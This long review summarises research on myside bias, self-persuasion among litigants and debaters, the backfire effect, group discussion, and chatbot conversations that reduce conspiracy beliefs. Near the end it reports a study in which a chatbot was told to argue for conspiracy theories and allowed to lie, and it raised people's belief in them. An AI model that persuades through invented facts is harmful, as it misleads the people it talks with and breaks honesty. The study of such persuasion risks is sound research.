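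Intelligence does help in one kind of task, where people judge whether a conclusion follows from premises they are told to accept. If all things that are smoked are good for the health, and cigarettes are smoked, it follows logically that cigarettes are good for the health, although this is false. More intelligent people are better at recognising that such a conclusion follows, but the instructions in these tasks tell them to ignore what they know. Participants in the car experiment were not told to set their loyalties aside, and people rarely are outside a courtroom. Stanovich and his colleagues think that intelligence helps people suspend a belief once they see the need to, but does little to help them see that need.

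This fits the larger studies of numeracy fairly well. Stagnaro's participants had to interpret figures without any warning that their politics might bias their answers. Numerate people were better at the arithmetic but just as prone to the bias as less numerate people.

The bias also seems to depend more on the topic than on the person. According to *The Elusive Search for Individual Differences in Myside Thinking* (2022), a person who shows strong myside bias on one issue may not show it on an unrelated one, and neither ability nor thinking style predicts who will be more biased. The paper proposes an explanation based on memetic theory, which treats ideas as spreading from person to person somewhat as genes do. Some beliefs may survive because they come with ready answers to objections, or because their holders learn to see doubt as disloyal. People who pick up such a belief will defend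 it strongly, even if they are open-minded about most other things.

Kahan's theory could accommodate part of this, because only a few factual questions become badges of group membership, and a person may care about one group and not another. It does predict that loyal members of a party will be biased on most of the issues that define the party, so those issues would test it harder than unrelated ones. Also, if researchers measure a person's bias as the difference between a few ratings, much of the score is noise, and noisy scores on two issues will hardly correlate even if some people really are more biased than others. *Ideologically biased evaluation of evidence*, a recent attempt to improve the measurement, uses signal detection theory, as Hubeny's team did, to score individuals.

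### Open-minded thinking and humility

Some researchers think people's attitude toward their own beliefs is what protects them from myside bias. This attitude, called actively open-minded thinking, is the disposition to look for evidence against one's own view and to change that view when the evidence is good. Researchers usually measure it by asking people how much they agree with statements about how people should think.

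Studies partly disagree about whether people who score higher on scales of actively open-minded thinking are less biased. In 1997 Stanovich and West reported that students with higher scores judged arguments more by their quality and less by whether they agreed with the conclusion. Later work on myside bias, including their own, has mostly found that thinking dispositions do not reduce it. In 2016 Kahan and Corbin found that American liberals and conservatives with high scores disagreed more about climate change than those with low scores, though this does not show that either side judged the evidence unfairly.

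Research on intellectual humility, the recognition that one's own beliefs may be wrong, is more encouraging. *Greater intellectual humility is associated with reduced political myside bias* (Dolan, 2022) describes a study of 975 people by Shauna Bowes and colleagues. People who scored higher on humility gave more similar ratings to a Democratic and a Republican candidate who had each reversed their position on an issue. They were also more willing to read news that contradicted their views. The link between humility and lower bias was about as strong in both parties and held even among people with firm convictions.

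In one task, participants chose which of two students should get a $30,000 scholarship. One was president of the Young Democrats and the other of the Young Republicans, and the student from the party opposing the participant's own always had better grades. Humbler participants were more likely to choose the student with better grades. This is the most persuasive part of the study, because grades are a fairly clear standard and political beliefs are a poor reason to ignore them.

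The humility scores are less persuasive. People rated themselves by agreeing or disagreeing with statements about, for example, their willingness to revise important beliefs when they learn something new. Someone who wants to look fair can claim to be willing and also give the two candidates matching ratings, and people notice bias in others more easily than in themselves. Stanovich and Toplak concluded in 2019 that similar statements on their own scale put religious people at a disadvantage, because those people took "beliefs" to mean their faith. A devout person might refuse to revise their faith and still be willing to change their mind about taxes.

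Bowes and colleagues did not recruit political extremists. They also did not try to make anyone humbler, so their results can't show whether humility reduces bias or whether people who care little about party politics find it easy to be humble about it.

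## What preparing to argue does to the arguer's own beliefs

People who expect to argue for a position tend to become surer of it. This is hard to study in everyday life, because most people argue for things they already believe. A lawyer who is unusually confident in her client's case may have persuaded herself while preparing it, or she may have taken it because it looked strong.

Researchers can separate these explanations by choosing sides at random, as Hubeny's team did with Team Spain and Team Greece. If a coin toss decides who defends a proposal and who attacks it, any later difference in belief comes from having a side, an effect researchers call self-persuasion. Participants must know the draw was random, or they may assume the experimenter gave them the stronger case. The method rules out prior beliefs as the cause but doesn't identify the actual cause, because someone with a side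 to defend usually wants it to win and also spends more time thinking about the arguments for it.

### Mock litigants

In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues had pairs of people negotiate over a real Texas lawsuit in which a motorcyclist had sued a driver for $100,000. One person played the motorcyclist and the other the driver. Both read the same 27 pages of testimony and knew the other had too. They had half an hour to agree on a payment, and every five minutes of delay cost each side $5,000 in legal fees. If they failed to agree, the motorcyclist got the $30,560 that a judge had awarded after reading the same file. Participants took home a dollar for every $10,000 they won or saved.

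Before negotiating, everyone guessed the judge's award, with a dollar bonus for a guess within $5,000, and said what a neutral person would consider a fair settlement. Some participants learned their roles before reading the file, and others only after reading it and making their guesses. The gap between the motorcyclist's guess and the driver's was about $25,000 larger among pairs who learned their roles first, a difference nearly as large as the award itself. Those pairs also failed to settle more often.

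In earlier experiments with the same case, motorcyclists' guesses were almost twice as high as drivers', and pairs with very different guesses were much more likely to end up in a costly dispute (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff 1997, *Creating Convergence*). But stubborn people might both make selfish guesses and refuse to compromise, so the biased guesses may not have caused the disputes. Varying when people learned their roles deals with this problem, because chance decided which pairs would be biased.

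The guesses cannot show when the bias arises, since participants who learned their roles last had no role when they guessed. The negotiations are more informative, because by then everyone had a role. If people could distort the file as easily after reading it as during reading, both groups should have had equal trouble settling. According to *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006), the researchers reasoned that people find it easier to take in information in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate they have already made. *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) repeated the experiment and found effects about half the original size.

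Babcock's participants still wanted to win when they made their guesses. Engel and Glöckner (2012), in *Role-Induced Bias in Court*, removed that motive. They randomly assigned 149 students to act as interns for the prosecution or the defence in a case of theft from a company safe, and gave them 20 minutes to sketch a pleading. The role then ended, and the students guessed how a real German court had decided the case. A correct answer earned €5, and nothing else they did affected their pay. The prosecution interns predicted a conviction 14 percentage points more often than the defence interns, and put the probability that the accused was guilty 16 points higher.

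The bias persisted in a further experiment with a larger bonus, and in another where students predicted the ruling to prepare for plea bargaining, so that a biased forecast would hurt their own side. Engel and Glöckner think that people who form a coherent story about a case play down the evidence that conflicts with it, and keep doing so when their goal changes. The students no longer had a reason to favour a side when they made their predictions, but wanting to do well in the role may have influenced the story they formed earlier.

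### Debating competitions

These experiments used unfamiliar roles and small stakes. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, instead studied 473 experienced debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions, two of them online. The debaters, mostly university students, argued over 19 motions, such as one regretting the European Union's introduction of freedom of movement. Organisers announce each motion and randomly assign teams to support or oppose it. Debaters have 15 minutes to prepare, without researching the topic, and then debate for about an hour. Judges score every speaker, and success brings status, so the debaters had good reason to be as persuasive as they could.

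They answered questions at the start of the competition, after preparing for each debate, and again when the debate ended but before they heard the result. There were three kinds of question:

- **Facts.** Debaters gave the probability that a statement was true, such as that more than 35% of British people interviewed in a 2018 survey thought that the Schengen area, Europe's zone of passport-free travel, had more disadvantages than advantages for the UK. Each statement would help one side if true.
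- **Confidence.** They gave the probability that the side supporting the motion would win most of the debates in other rooms. Leaving out their own debate meant that the answer did not depend on how well they expected to speak.
- **Attitudes.** They divided up to €10 between a neutral charity and one whose work suited one side of the motion.

The payment rule for the questions about facts and confidence rewarded honest answers. The chance of winning a prize fell with the square of the error, so a debater who thought a statement 70% likely to be true would expect a 79% chance of winning by answering 70%, but a 75% chance by answering 90%.

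The two groups gave the same answers on the facts at the start. The table shows how far apart they were later. A positive number means that supporters of the motion leaned further toward it than opponents did.

| Measure | Gap after preparing | Same gap in standard deviations | Gap after the debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts (points out of 100) | 7.2 | 0.26 | 5.1 |
| Confidence (points out of 100) | 5.9 | 0.23 | 7.9 (online only) |
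| Charity (steps on a nine-step scale) | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

Fifteen minutes of preparation moved the two sides about a quarter of a standard deviation apart in their factual beliefs and their confidence. It had no clear effect on the charity question. The researchers suspect that online debaters rushed this question, which was the last and most complicated.

Averaged over the three measures, the effect was about 21% of the average in seven laboratory studies of self-persuasion, including Babcock's. Without the charity question, leaving only facts and confidence, it was about 28%. To explain the gap, Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that journals may favour large effects and that laboratory researchers may choose topics that leave plenty of room for self-persuasion. The topic clearly matters. The shift in factual beliefs was more than three times the average on a motion about hiring private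 military companies to fight terrorism, and it was in the opposite direction on two of the 15 motions the researchers report separately.

Having to argue for a motion made a difference of 7.2 points to debaters' factual beliefs. That is a small effect, a quarter of a standard deviation, but it is larger than the 4.6-point difference made by having left-wing or right-wing views that suited the motion. Politics would probably matter more in the general population, because most of these debaters leaned left and some motions did not divide left from right.

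Listening to the other side for an hour did not close the gaps in factual beliefs or confidence. The factual gap narrowed by about 2 points, and the confidence gap among online debaters widened by about 1, but chance could explain either change. The study could probably have detected a halving of the factual gap, but not a small reduction. Online debaters did take in what their opponents said, since they could name an average of 3.5 arguments for the other side after the debate, up from 2.8 before. In the online competitions, the effect on factual beliefs was still 80% of its initial size when the qualifying rounds ended on the second day.

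The debate did narrow the gap on the facts between left-wing and right-wing debaters, from 4.6 points to 1.4. It gave all of them a reason to hold on to the side they had drawn, but many had just argued against their own politics, so it gave them no reason to hold on to their political views.

Online, the prize was €5 for some questions and €50 for others. The larger prize made almost no difference to the factual gap, with a margin of error of about plus or minus 6 points. The confidence gap was 9 points with the small prize and 5 with the large one, a substantial reduction if real, though it could be chance. Self-persuasion therefore persisted when the prize was ten times larger, but the experiment doesn't rule out that the prize reduced it. The results also suggest that most debaters believed their answers, since people who were only showing loyalty to their side would have had a good reason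 to stop when €50 was at stake.

More experienced debaters showed less than half as much self-persuasion on the facts as the others, but just as much in confidence. Schwardmann and colleagues paid the competition judges, who were experienced debaters themselves, to forecast the debaters' answers. The judges predicted a confidence gap of 7.7 points, close to the actual gap of 7.2 online, and overestimated the factual gap by about a third.

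Self-persuasion is therefore hard to defend as sensible updating, since a Bayesian cannot expect evidence to make her more confident on average. A debater who draws the supporting side knows she will spend her 15 minutes looking mainly for arguments in favour. Finding some should barely change her belief, because she would have found arguments against if she had drawn the other side.

### Arguing compared with party loyalty

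*Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* (Little and Nunnari, 2025) reports two experiments on whether arguing has an effect that loyalty to a group lacks, which the debaters' experience does not show. The experiments relied on the order in which people receive information. Someone who updates by Bayes' rule ends up with the same belief whatever the order. But people can dismiss an unwelcome argument only if they know it is unwelcome. If a Democrat reads an argument against a proposal and learns only afterwards that her party supports it, she has already taken the argument in.

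In the party experiment, about 1,500 American Democrats and Republicans considered six proposals from recent state ballots, such as one to introduce ranked-choice voting in Colorado. Each proposal had supporters and opponents among politicians of both parties, so the researchers could truthfully show some people two Democratic supporters and two Republican opponents, and show others the reverse. Everyone also read a reason for or against the proposal, randomly placed before or after the politicians' positions.

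People were about 12 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for a proposal when their own party's politicians supported it and the other party's opposed it than when the positions were reversed. Reading a reason for the proposal rather than one against it made a difference of about 5 points. It made no detectable difference whether people saw the politicians' positions before or after the reason. If loyalty had led people to dismiss unwelcome reasons, the politicians' positions should have had a larger effect when they came first, but the estimated effect was 0.8 points smaller. People did rate a reason as more persuasive when it fitted their party's position, but sincere trust in their party would explain that equally well.

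The test could easily have missed an effect, however, because the reasons moved people by only about 5 points in total. Even people who ignored every unwelcome reason would have produced an order effect of only about 2.5 points. The results exclude an effect much above 1 point, so they rule out people ignoring all unwelcome reasons but not giving them somewhat less weight. The proposals also had no strong connection to either party, and people may defend their party's position more fiercely on abortion or immigration.

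The arguing experiment used some of the same proposals but left out the politicians. About 1,500 other people each considered three proposals and were randomly assigned to write an argument for or against each one. They could earn a bonus for being more persuasive than another participant. They read four pieces of information about the proposal, either before or after learning which side they had to argue.

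Among people who learned which side they would argue after reading the information, those who argued for a proposal were 7.1 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for it than those who argued against it. Among people who learned their side before reading, the difference was 11.8 points. Having to argue a side therefore shifted people's opinions even when they had read the information without a side in mind, and reading with a side in mind added nearly 5 points. The effects on how people thought others would vote were about half as large.

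Little and Nunnari also asked people for their opinion after each piece of information. While they were reading, people who knew they would argue in favour moved about 2 points further toward the proposal than people who knew they would argue against it. This difference accounts for about half of the extra effect. In their arguments, people who knew their side also made more use of information that helped it. Little and Nunnari had not planned these two analyses in detail beforehand. A planned test of whether people remembered helpful information better found no clear effect.

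Little and Nunnari conclude that arguing produces more motivated reasoning than party loyalty does. But the two experiments differ in other ways. People in the arguing experiment read four pieces of information instead of one, so they had more to be selective about, and they had a writing task to prepare for. An order effect also doesn't prove that people believed what they wanted to believe, since someone who has to defend a proposal will naturally notice whatever helps, even without wanting the proposal to be right.

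### Looking for information before an argument

In the experiments with litigants, debaters and voters, participants either had access to the same information or could search only their own memory. In *The Lifespan Development of Biased Information-Seeking*, Özkan and Ronfard let people choose what to find out. They tested 480 people in Canada, in six age groups ranging from five-year-olds to adults up to 55. Each person guessed, without any evidence, which of two paths a character had taken to a city, and could then pick one to seven of eight envelopes. An envelope's colour showed which path it was about, and a thumbs-up or thumbs-down sign showed whether its contents were positive or negative.

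Some participants had to find out whether they had guessed the right path, while others had to convince another player that they had. The researchers measured myside bias as the share of the envelopes a person chose that either supported the guessed path or counted against the other one, so someone choosing evenly would score a half. Participants who only had to find out showed no bias at any age, but those who had to convince someone were biased from the age of five, and the bias grew with age. Older participants were also more likely to look for evidence against the other path, which takes more planning than collecting support for one's own. Naveed (2026), in *Inside the Belief Bubble*, quotes Özkan as saying that "when we have an accuracy goal, we can be debiased".

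Mercier and Sperber's argumentative theory predicts this pattern. But choosing helpful envelopes is not a mistake for someone trying to convince another player, any more than it is for a lawyer. The scores measure what people looked for, not whether they came to believe in their path more strongly. Myside bias also appears when people do not expect to argue. Hart and colleagues found a preference for congenial information across dozens of experiments, in many of which people did not expect an argument. The participants in those experiments mostly had opinions or decisions of their own, whereas few people would care whether a guess about a path was right.

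### Self-deception or one-sided attention

One explanation of self-persuasion is that it makes people more convincing. In 2011 the psychologist William von Hippel and the biologist Robert Trivers proposed that people deceive themselves to deceive others better. Someone who argues for a claim they do not believe may give themselves away through nervousness or other signs of inner conflict, which they can avoid by first coming to believe the claim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006), philosophers disagree about almost every aspect of self-deception, but at a minimum it involves a motive or emotion that leads someone to hold a false belief despite evidence against it.

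Some findings fit this theory. In a 2019 experiment with 688 people, those who knew they would have to persuade others that they had done well on an intelligence test became about 6 points more confident that they had. In the debating competitions, speakers whose initial beliefs matched the side they later drew scored slightly higher. That difference could be due to chance, or those speakers may have known more arguments for their side.

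A simpler explanation is that preparing to persuade people means spending time on one side's arguments, and that this changes beliefs whether or not anyone benefits from the change. Yunhao Zhang and David Rand compared the two explanations in an experiment, reported in *Self-Persuasion When Incentivized to Persuade Other People* (2024). They paid some people to write messages persuading others to support or oppose a social issue, and paid others only to summarise the arguments on one side. If self-persuasion exists to make people convincing, it should be much weaker among those writing summaries, because they have nobody to convince.

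In *Self-persuasion does not imply self-deception* (2025), Little and Nunnari report that the two tasks had similar effects. One-sided attention therefore seems to be enough to produce self-persuasion. Self-deception may still add to the effect when the audience is physically present or the claim is shameful, since a person writing to strangers has no nervous habits to hide.

One-sided attention also explains why Engel and Glöckner's students stayed biased after their roles had ended, and why Babcock and colleagues could reduce the bias by asking litigants to list the weaknesses in their own case. It may not fully explain the change in the debaters' beliefs. After preparing, they had thought of almost one more argument for their own side than for the other, and Schwardmann and colleagues estimate that this imbalance accounted for 44% of the shift in confidence but only 14% of the shift in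 factual beliefs. Attention's real share could be larger, because counting arguments is a crude way to measure it, but the debaters' wish to win may also have affected which facts seemed plausible to them.

Attention also doesn't explain why people fail to allow for what they left out. Debaters know that they spent 15 minutes on one side, and could correct for it. People often overlook missing evidence even when they have no stake in the answer, so the debaters may have made an ordinary mistake. They may also have been less inclined to look for the mistake because it favoured them. These experiments can't separate the two explanations.

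Outside experiments, people usually choose which side to argue for, so self-persuasion will tend to strengthen beliefs they already hold. Little and Nunnari therefore suspect that politicians and activists, who argue for a living or in much of their spare time, are more prone to motivated reasoning than ordinary voters. Most research, however, has studied voters. They also suggest that arguing against one's own view could reduce polarisation, and the debaters whose political differences shrank after arguing the other side are some evidence for this.

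## Whether counter-evidence and discussion change minds

The debaters listened to an hour of opposing arguments and stayed about as far apart as before. But they were trying to win, and most people who come across evidence against their beliefs are not competing. For several years after 2010, many journalists and some researchers thought such evidence made people hold their beliefs more firmly.

### The backfire effect

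In 2005 and 2006, the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler ran five experiments with students at a Catholic university in the American Midwest. The students read an invented news article in which a politician made a dubious claim, for instance about the Iraq war or stem cell research. Some versions included a correction. In two of the five experiments, the correction strengthened the false belief among the students most inclined to hold it. Conservatives who read that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction, for example, became more convinced that American troops had found some. Nyhan and Reifler published the results in 2010 and called this the backfire effect.

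The finding became famous well beyond political science. The photographer Wolfgang Tillmans made it the starting point for an issue of a German arts yearbook, according to Livingston's *The Nature of Beliefs* (2023). The finding also seemed to fit earlier work by Charles Taber and Milton Lodge, who in 2006 had given students arguments about gun control and affirmative action and asked them to judge the arguments fairly. Students who knew a lot about politics and felt strongly still favoured their own side's arguments, and their attitudes became more extreme.

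Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter then looked for backfire on a much larger scale. In the first version of their study, 8,100 people saw corrections of politicians' claims on 36 topics (Poynter, 2016). Only the correction about Iraqi weapons backfired, and it stopped doing so when they worded it more simply. The final version, *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (Wood and Porter, 2017; published in *Political Behavior*, 2019), reported five experiments with more than 10,100 people and 52 issues, and no correction backfired. Corrections made beliefs more accurate on 85% of the issues among liberals, 96% among moderates and 83% among conservatives (Mind Hacks, *the backfire effect is elusive*, 2018).

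In *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, Nyhan (2021) accepts that backfire is extremely rare and points out that three of the original five experiments had not found it. Nyhan and Reifler had also worked with Wood and Porter on a study in which correcting a claim by Donald Trump about crime made people's beliefs about crime more accurate, whichever candidate they supported.

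False beliefs can still last for years. In a 2015 poll, 42% of Americans, including 51% of Republicans, believed that American troops had found weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. Nyhan explains that corrections often wear off, while politicians and friendly news outlets keep repeating the false claim. After Barack Obama released his full birth certificate in April 2011, more Americans accepted that he was born in the United States, but by 2012 the share who did had fallen back to its earlier level.

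Many people also never see the correction. Before the 2016 election, only 3% of Americans who read a fact-checked article on an untrustworthy website also read the fact-check. Experimenters show participants the correction, so they measure its effect on people who see it but not how often people see corrections in everyday life.

### Moving in the same direction

The political scientist Alexander Coppock argues in *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022) that people on opposite sides usually respond to the same information by moving in the same direction and by similar amounts. In an early example, Guess and Coppock's capital punishment experiment, reports against deterrence lowered belief in it about as much among people with extreme views as among the rest. Nyhan also describes such parallel changes as common in recent studies.

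People can respond to evidence and remain as divided as before. Suppose supporters of a policy rate it 70 out of 100 on average, and opponents rate it 30. Both groups read a favourable study and move up five points, to 75 and 35, so the gap is still 40 points. If they then read an equally strong unfavourable study, both groups return to where they started. A survey that recorded only the gap would not detect either change.

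Parallel movement counts against the idea that people simply reject unwelcome evidence, since a favourable study would then move supporters and leave opponents where they were. It is weaker evidence that people weigh welcome and unwelcome evidence equally, because unbiased people who start with different beliefs should not always move by the same number of points. In the homework example, a study against homework should lower the woman's belief by 27 points, from 80% to 53%, but her sceptical neighbour's by only 13. If she also moved by only 13 points, their movement would be parallel, but she would have treated the result as about twice as likely if homework does not help than if it does, when it is really three and a half times as likely. Most experiments on political attitudes use rating scales rather than probabilities, so nobody can say exactly how far each side should have moved.

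People's wishes could also have biased their beliefs before the experiment began. Someone who always doubles the odds of a claim he likes will respond to new evidence exactly as an unbiased person does, but he will always think the claim more likely than he should. People's beliefs about a fact can also change in parallel while they disagree about what the fact means, as happened with Democrats and Republicans over casualties in Iraq. Nyhan cites mixed evidence on whether correcting people's factual beliefs changes their opinions of policies.

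Parallel movement is good evidence about how people respond to a study that someone hands them, but weaker evidence about which studies they look for or what they conclude about policy.

### Discussing problems with a provable answer

Mercier and Sperber's favourite evidence that people reason better together than alone comes from Wason's four-card problem, in which people choose among 4, E, 7 and K to test a rule about vowels and even numbers. In 1998 David Moshman and Molly Geil gave the problem to students working alone and to groups of five or six. *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning* reports that about 9% of individuals and 70% of groups succeeded. It also cites two other comparisons, in which the success rates were 50% for groups against 9% for individuals, and 63% against 20%.

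A larger group is more likely to include someone who can solve the problem alone, but that doesn't fully explain the difference. If each person has a 9% chance of solving it, a group of five has a 38% chance of including a solver, and a group of six has a 43% chance. Even if every solver convinced everyone else, far fewer than 70% of groups would succeed, so some groups must have found the answer together.

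Suppose one student wants to turn over E and 4. Another asks what they would learn from the 4, and they realise that neither a vowel nor a consonant behind it could break the rule. A third suggests the 7, because a vowel there would break it. Each student has contributed to the right answer, though none of them began with it. *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning* reports that researchers attributed the improvement to joint reasoning rather than imitation or group pressure. People, including psychologists who specialise in reasoning, underestimate how much discussion helps with this problem.

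A group could also do well by following its most confident member, if that person is usually right. To separate the effect of arguments from that of confidence, Emmanuel Trouche, Emmanuel Sander and Mercier gave people written arguments against their answers in a 2014 study, without showing how confident the writer was. Many people with a wrong answer adopted the right one, and hardly anyone with the right answer adopted a wrong one. *The potential for effective reasoning guides children's preference for small group discussion* describes similar findings in the wider research on groups, where one person can persuade a mistaken majority and the strength of the argument predicts success better than the person's confidence does.

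One puzzle from this research shows why. Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? Most people say there is no way to tell, because they do not know whether Linda is married. But the answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, who is not, and if she is unmarried, Paul is looking at her. Once someone explains this, listeners can check it for themselves and do not need to trust the speaker.

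In 2017 Claidière, Trouche and Mercier studied how a correct answer to a problem spreads through larger groups. It spread when people could discuss the problem, but little or not at all when they could only see each other's answers. People may doubt a lone correct answer when most others disagree with it, but the majority cannot refute the argument for that answer.

### Discussing questions without one

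Discussion has this advantage only when people agree on what would count as proof. The puzzle about Linda can be solved by checking two cases, but no argument can settle the death penalty debate that way, because people disagree about which studies are sound, how to weigh them, and what matters apart from deterrence.

Discussion can still help when neither side has proof. *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* reports an experiment in which pairs of people discussed a choice after one had received stronger evidence than the other. People with strong evidence persuaded their partners on 61% of trials, and those with weak evidence did so on 32%. The pairs disagreed on the remaining 7%. People with strong evidence were more confident, averaging 70 out of 100 against 57, so confidence was a useful signal. It would be less useful in a political argument, where people may be confident because they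 have spent years hearing only one side.

When the members of a group already agree, discussion often leaves them with a more extreme version of their view, an effect psychologists call group polarisation. Suppose six neighbours each mildly favour a bypass. Each knows two arguments for it that the others don't, and all six know the same argument against it. Once they have shared these, each knows twelve arguments for the bypass and one against. Any one of those arguments might be a good reason to become more confident, but it is a mistake to forget that six opponents would have produced a different list. People may also move toward the group's view just to be liked.

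David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie observed group polarisation in a study, published in 2007, of 63 people from two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs. People met in small groups with others from their own city to discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. The Boulder groups became more liberal on all three issues, and the Colorado Springs groups became more conservative. Opinions given anonymously shifted too, so people were not just being polite to the group. The views of people in the same group also became more alike.

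Belonging to a group may affect how much evidence children gather, even without a discussion. In *Group membership biases children’s evaluation of evidence*, children had to work out whether a set of boxes held more elephants or lions. Children who had joined a group opened fewer boxes before deciding than those who had not.

A different kind of discussion produced the opposite result in 2019, when James Fishkin and colleagues invited more than 500 registered voters, chosen to represent the whole United States, to Texas for a long weekend to discuss five political issues. They read balanced briefing material, met in mixed groups with moderators, and questioned experts and politicians. A separate group answered the same survey questions without attending. Many of the largest differences between the parties shrank. Republican support for making undocumented immigrants return home before they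 could apply to live in the country legally fell from about 80% to about 40%. Democrats' and Republicans' feelings toward each other also warmed by more than 10 points on a 100-point scale.

The mixed groups are an obvious explanation for the difference between Texas and Colorado, but the two events differed in almost everything else. The voters in Texas had briefings, experts and a whole weekend, so they may have changed their minds mostly because of what they read. They had also agreed to travel to a political discussion, which someone who hates hearing the other side is unlikely to do. The comparison still fits the argumentative theory, since Mercier and Sperber think biased reasoners need someone to disagree with them, and people in Colorado had no one who did.

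### Long conversations with a chatbot

Most people do not have an informed and patient opponent to argue with. A fact-checker writes one correction for everyone, but believers in the same conspiracy theory may have different reasons. For example, someone who doubts the moon landings because the flag seemed to wave needs to hear that it had a rod along its top edge. A general statement that the landings were real does not address that reason.

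In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) used a chatbot to address people's own reasons for believing a conspiracy theory. Their two experiments involved 2,190 Americans who believed one. Participants described the theory and the evidence that convinced them in their own words. OpenAI's language model GPT-4 Turbo summarised the theory in a sentence, and participants rated how sure they were that it was true, from 0 to 100. They then had a three-round conversation with the model, averaging about eight minutes. The model tried to persuade some participants that the theory was false, and talked with a control group about something unrelated.

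In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more among people who discussed their theory than in the control group (d = 1.15). In the second, it fell by 12.3 points more (d = 0.79). Both effects are large, around a fifth of people's original confidence. In the first experiment, 27% of those who discussed their theory ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4% of the control group. The drop in belief was about the same size ten days and two months later. It was smaller, about 6 points, among people who called the theory extremely important to their view of the world.

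In June 2026 the journal *Science* warned readers about problems in the paper. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* reports that the researchers had not applied their rules for screening participants consistently, and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data in September 2026, which cover 2,044 believers with complete answers and still show a fall in belief of about 20% that lasted two months. The detailed figures above come from the original version. In Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, Nyhan, who had no part in the study, says that he and his students reproduced the result in two experiments of their own.

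Researchers have since tried the method on beliefs that matter more to people's politics or identity. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) studied 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. Talking to a chatbot reduced their confidence in those claims more than an unrelated conversation or a plain statement that the claims were wrong. Confidence fell most among the strongest believers, perhaps partly because it had more room to fall. Rand's *AI dialogues reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories and antisemitism* summarises an experiment in which 1,224 Americans who endorsed an antisemitic conspiracy theory either talked to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or joined one of two control groups. Belief in the theory fell among those who talked to Claude, and those of them who had disliked Jews at the start came to view Jews more favourably.

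Conspiracy theories may be easier to correct while they are new. The experiment in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* involved 789 Americans in the days after the July 2024 assassination attempt on Trump. Uko (2026), in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, reports that chatbots reduced belief in emerging conspiracy theories. But members of the original team ran most of these studies, so Nyhan's independent experiments are especially useful.

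### Why the conversations work

A chatbot might persuade people by being friendly, seeming neutral, or wearing them down. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, November 2026) reports two experiments with 2,193 people that removed such features one at a time. The table shows how far belief fell on the 100-point scale. Groups are not directly comparable across the two experiments because the second used a newer model, GPT-5.2.

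| What participants received | Fall in belief, experiment 1 | Fall in belief, experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard conversation | 10.9 | 14.6 |
| Told beforehand that the chatbot would try to change their mind | 9.1 | |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 | |
| Chatbot told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 | |
| Replies about half as long | 13.8 | |
| Chatbot told to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 | |
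| One tailored message, no conversation | | 11.8 |
| Conversation about something else | | 1.4 |

Only removing the facts made a clear difference. Without them, the chatbot still said that the theory was false, but it used analogies, stories and appeals to sympathy, such as asking people to think of the victims of the September 11 attacks. It gave fewer than one specific fact per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. A single message had an estimated 79% of the effect of a full conversation, so most of the benefit seems to come from giving people relevant evidence rather than from discussing it with them.

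The first experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points, more than half of the whole effect, so smaller influences could still exist. Telling the chatbot to avoid facts also removed its sources and reasoning, so the experiment does not show which of the three mattered most. The participants were online volunteers, who may be more open to argument than the most committed believers.

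The results fit Kunda's view that people reach the conclusion they want only if they can justify it, because a believer whose evidence has just been rebutted has less to justify it with. They also fit sensible updating, since someone who has heard only vague or irrelevant objections to a theory has good reason to keep believing it, and to change their mind when they hear a specific one. They are hard to reconcile with the stronger view that conspiracy believers do not respond to evidence because they want their theories to be true.

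But responding to evidence doesn't guarantee moving toward the truth. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with a chatbot about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers told the chatbot to argue for the theory with some people and against it with others, and allowed it to lie. It raised belief substantially in the first group and lowered it in the second, and arguing against the theory was not consistently more effective than arguing for it. People rated the chatbot as more informative when it argued for the theory.

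Listeners can't check a claim about a secret plot just by thinking, as they can with the Linda puzzle, so an invented fact can persuade them as well as a real one. Large changes of belief were still more common when the chatbot argued against a conspiracy theory, and later corrections could undo the harm when it argued for one. Telling the chatbot to use only accurate information also made it much worse at promoting conspiracy theories.

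### How much depends on trust

Trust in the source, which ought to matter when people cannot check the facts themselves, mattered only modestly in the conspiracy experiments. *Just the Facts* pools three experiments with 2,594 people, in which each extra point of trust in AI on a seven-point scale went with a fall in belief about 2 points larger. Even among people with low trust, belief fell by about 11 points more than in a control group. In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) found that the conversations worked about as well when people thought they were talking to a human expert, so the effect does not depend on believing that a machine is especially objective.

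Distrust of the chatbot's politics seems to matter more. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports a study of 2,144 Americans, run in December 2025 and January 2026. All of them held a view that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing, and each had a three-round conversation in which ChatGPT tried to change their mind. Some first read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed. Others also read about political donations or remarks by Sam Altman, the head of the company that makes ChatGPT, and saw a photograph of him with a politician from that party. The photographs and statements were genuine.

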